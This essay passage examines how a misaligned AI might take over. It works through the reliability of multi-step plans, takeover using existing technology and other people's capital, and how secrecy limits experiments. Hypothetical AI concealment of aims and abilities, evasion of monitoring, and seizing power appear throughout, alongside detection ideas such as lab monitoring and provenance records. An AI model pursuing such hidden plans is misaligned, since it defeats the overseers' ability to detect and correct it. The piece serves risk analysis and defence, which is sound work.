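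Giving each step of a plan a probability is more useful than sorting steps into possible and impossible. A plan with five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If the AI has a second, independent way to do each step, also 90% reliable, then a step fails only when both methods fail, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time.

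| Chance that one method works | Five steps, no fallback | Five steps, each with an independent fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 24% |
| 70% | 17% | 62% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.95% |

A careful planner can thus do very well with imperfect predictions, and one uncertain step need not doom a plan. But the fallbacks help this much only if they fail for unrelated reasons. The AI would design both methods using the same beliefs about the world, so one mistaken belief could make both fail.

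The gain shrinks quickly as the errors become more similar. Each method below still works 90% of the time:

| When the main method fails, the fallback also fails | Five-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent) | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 77% |
| 90% of the time | 62% |
| Every time | 59% |

In the last row, the AI has paid for five fallbacks and gained nothing.

A single mistake can also affect the whole plan. If there is a 10% chance that the AI holds a false belief that would ruin every step and every fallback, adding fallbacks can't raise the chance of success above 90%. The AI might calculate a higher figure because its calculation would rely on the false belief. Its estimate for each step could also be too high. If it thinks each step is 90% reliable and the true figure is 70%, the plan without fallbacks works 17% of the time instead of the 59% it expects.

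A good reasoner would know that its methods might share a weakness. It could test a step in advance, which requires an experiment, or choose a fallback that rests on different evidence. Some of the best evidence that a machine works is that people already use it, which favours plans built on existing technology.

### Plans that need no new technology

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen argued that an AI can often avoid problems that are hard to compute. A misaligned AI could do this on a large scale by choosing aims that don't require inventing any machine.

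Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will have either killed people "in more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He also thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, so evidence that nanotechnology is difficult would not reassure him much.

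Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI would not have to be superhuman to defeat humanity. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using an earlier forecast of computing costs, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could do research and other skilled work, earn money, and pay for more computers. If they all turned against humanity, he thinks their numbers and resources could be enough to defeat it.

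This route needs no new physics or chemistry, so it avoids most of the experiments that Sokolsky and titotal have in mind. It still requires capital, because the developer has to buy an enormous number of chips before the first copy can run. The AI then uses those chips without having to pay for them. The estimate also depends on how much computation each copy needs.

An AI that starts with little money might also earn the money it needs. If it had $10,000 and could double it every two months, it would have a billion dollars in a little under three years. Nobody knows whether an AI could keep up that rate, especially when its competitors have AIs too. If it could, thinking well would replace a large starting sum, but the AI would still need capital later and would take nearly three years to get it.

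Sokolsky considered a more extreme possibility, an AI that doesn't care whether it survives and so would need no supply chain after its attack. He replied that such an AI would have to either use dangers that people can already create, in which case it adds only somewhat to the risk, or invent new ones by trial and error. The first half of this reply is weak because very few people want to destroy humanity, and fewer still could work at it patiently for years. As the commenter on submarines argued, a capable actor that wanted to destroy humanity would raise the risk by much more than "somewhat".

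### Laboratories and money that people hand over

Companies and universities already let AI systems use expensive equipment because they want the results. GPT-5 directed about six months of experiments in Ginkgo's laboratory without owning anything. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist originally built for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system can now choose questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and interpret the results with little human help.

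Several people expect this to happen on a much larger scale. Karnofsky thinks people would do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. In the AI 2027 scenario, people voluntarily give more and more autonomy to AIs that seem aligned, and all seems well until the AIs have enough physical power to overcome humanity. Even in Sokolsky's forecast, the AI spends its 30 years persuading people to let it run complex experiments and supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much time and experimentation the AI would need, but neither expects it to pay for much itself.

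The GPT-5 project is good evidence that an AI can use capital it doesn't own, and an AI has less need to economize when someone else is paying. The laboratory still tested more than 36,000 mixtures, so the project isn't evidence that an AI can do without experiments.

The owners also decide what the equipment is for. Experiments on cheaper proteins or yeast produce data about proteins and yeast, which may be useless for the AI's own aims. How much the AI could gain depends on how much its aims overlap with people's. The overlap might be small today for molecular machines, but it would be very large for robots and power stations, which people have good reason to build anyway.

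Owners could also keep better track of what they are paying for. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that scientists choose which experiments to run while the AI keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. The proposal is meant to improve research, but the record would also help people notice experiments that have no good reason behind them. It would help less if the AI alone wrote the reasons and nobody checked them.

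### The price of secrecy

An AI whose aims people would oppose has to hide those aims, and this limits how much it can learn by trying things. titotal points out that each experiment is a chance for somebody to discover the plan. If every experiment has the same chance *q* of revealing it, independently of the others, then

chance of staying hidden through *n* experiments = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each experiment carries a 1% risk of exposing the AI, it has about an even chance of remaining hidden through 69 experiments. The GPT-5 project filled 580 plates. A secret project of that size would have a 0.3% chance of staying hidden if each plate carried a 1% risk, and a 56% chance if each carried a 0.1% risk. Needing fewer experiments is therefore much more valuable to a hidden AI than to an ordinary laboratory, which saves only time and materials.

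These risks are unlikely to be independent, for much the same reason that fallbacks aren't. Running five hundred plates is hardly more dangerous to the AI than running one if nobody is looking, but a competent monitor who checks everything might catch it on the first. titotal accordingly suggests watching for AI experiments as a safety measure. This would work best against plans that need many unusual experiments, and hardly at all against plans that need none.

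Failure is also more dangerous for a misaligned AI than for an open project, whose staff can try again after a failed experiment. A failed attempt to seize power could lead people to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make another. An AI that attempts a takeover may be in a similar position, and it would have to rely on predictions that it could not fully test without giving itself away.

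A misaligned AI that has to hide its plans also can't spend as much computing power thinking about them. titotal imagines a developer comparing two AI models, one of which secretly spends half its computing power on simulating proteins. That model does its assigned work more slowly, so the developer replaces it or investigates why. Christiano argues that developers train AIs to do impressive things, which works against any AI that conceals its abilities. He therefore expects that by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will already have seen AIs do things nearly as impressive.

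The risk of discovery restrains an AI only if people are able and willing to act on what they discover, which is not guaranteed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Christiano thinks the world might respond to a known danger in a completely unproductive way, and says COVID lowered his confidence.

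Keeping its research secret would also slow an AI down. One commenter on *Contra EY* agreed that an AI would need lots of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but was unsure it would have to be as slow as people. The commenter thought secrecy might be a big constraint, and expected research to go significantly faster than human research if people cooperated. An AI that works openly can use many laboratories at once, but only on projects their owners accept.

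### Little money, few experiments, little time

Yudkowsky's scenario makes the AI cheap, sparing with experiments and fast all at once. Other forecasts separate these qualities. Binder's describes economic growth and not a takeover, but it shows what rapid construction would take:

| Forecast | Money | New physical experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The price of an order | Almost none | Very little |
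| Sokolsky | Mostly other people's | Many | At least 30 years |
| Cold Takes | A developer's computers, then the AIs' earnings | Few | No estimate |
| Binder | Investors', in enormous amounts | Few, because the production methods exist | Several years for total output to double |

Evidence that intelligence can replace one resource often doesn't show that it can replace the others. Alpöge and Claude needed no physical experiments to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they needed months of work and a lot of chips. Moderna never had to change its Covid vaccine's design, but testing and authorisation took the rest of 2020, and governments spent billions.

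The differences also affect which precautions would work. Keeping an AI from having its own bank account would do little if investors were eager to pay for everything it proposed. Watching laboratories could expose an AI that had to test a new technology, but not one that relied on existing software and machines. If an AI needed people to cooperate with it openly for many years, they would have time to stop, provided they realized soon enough that they should.
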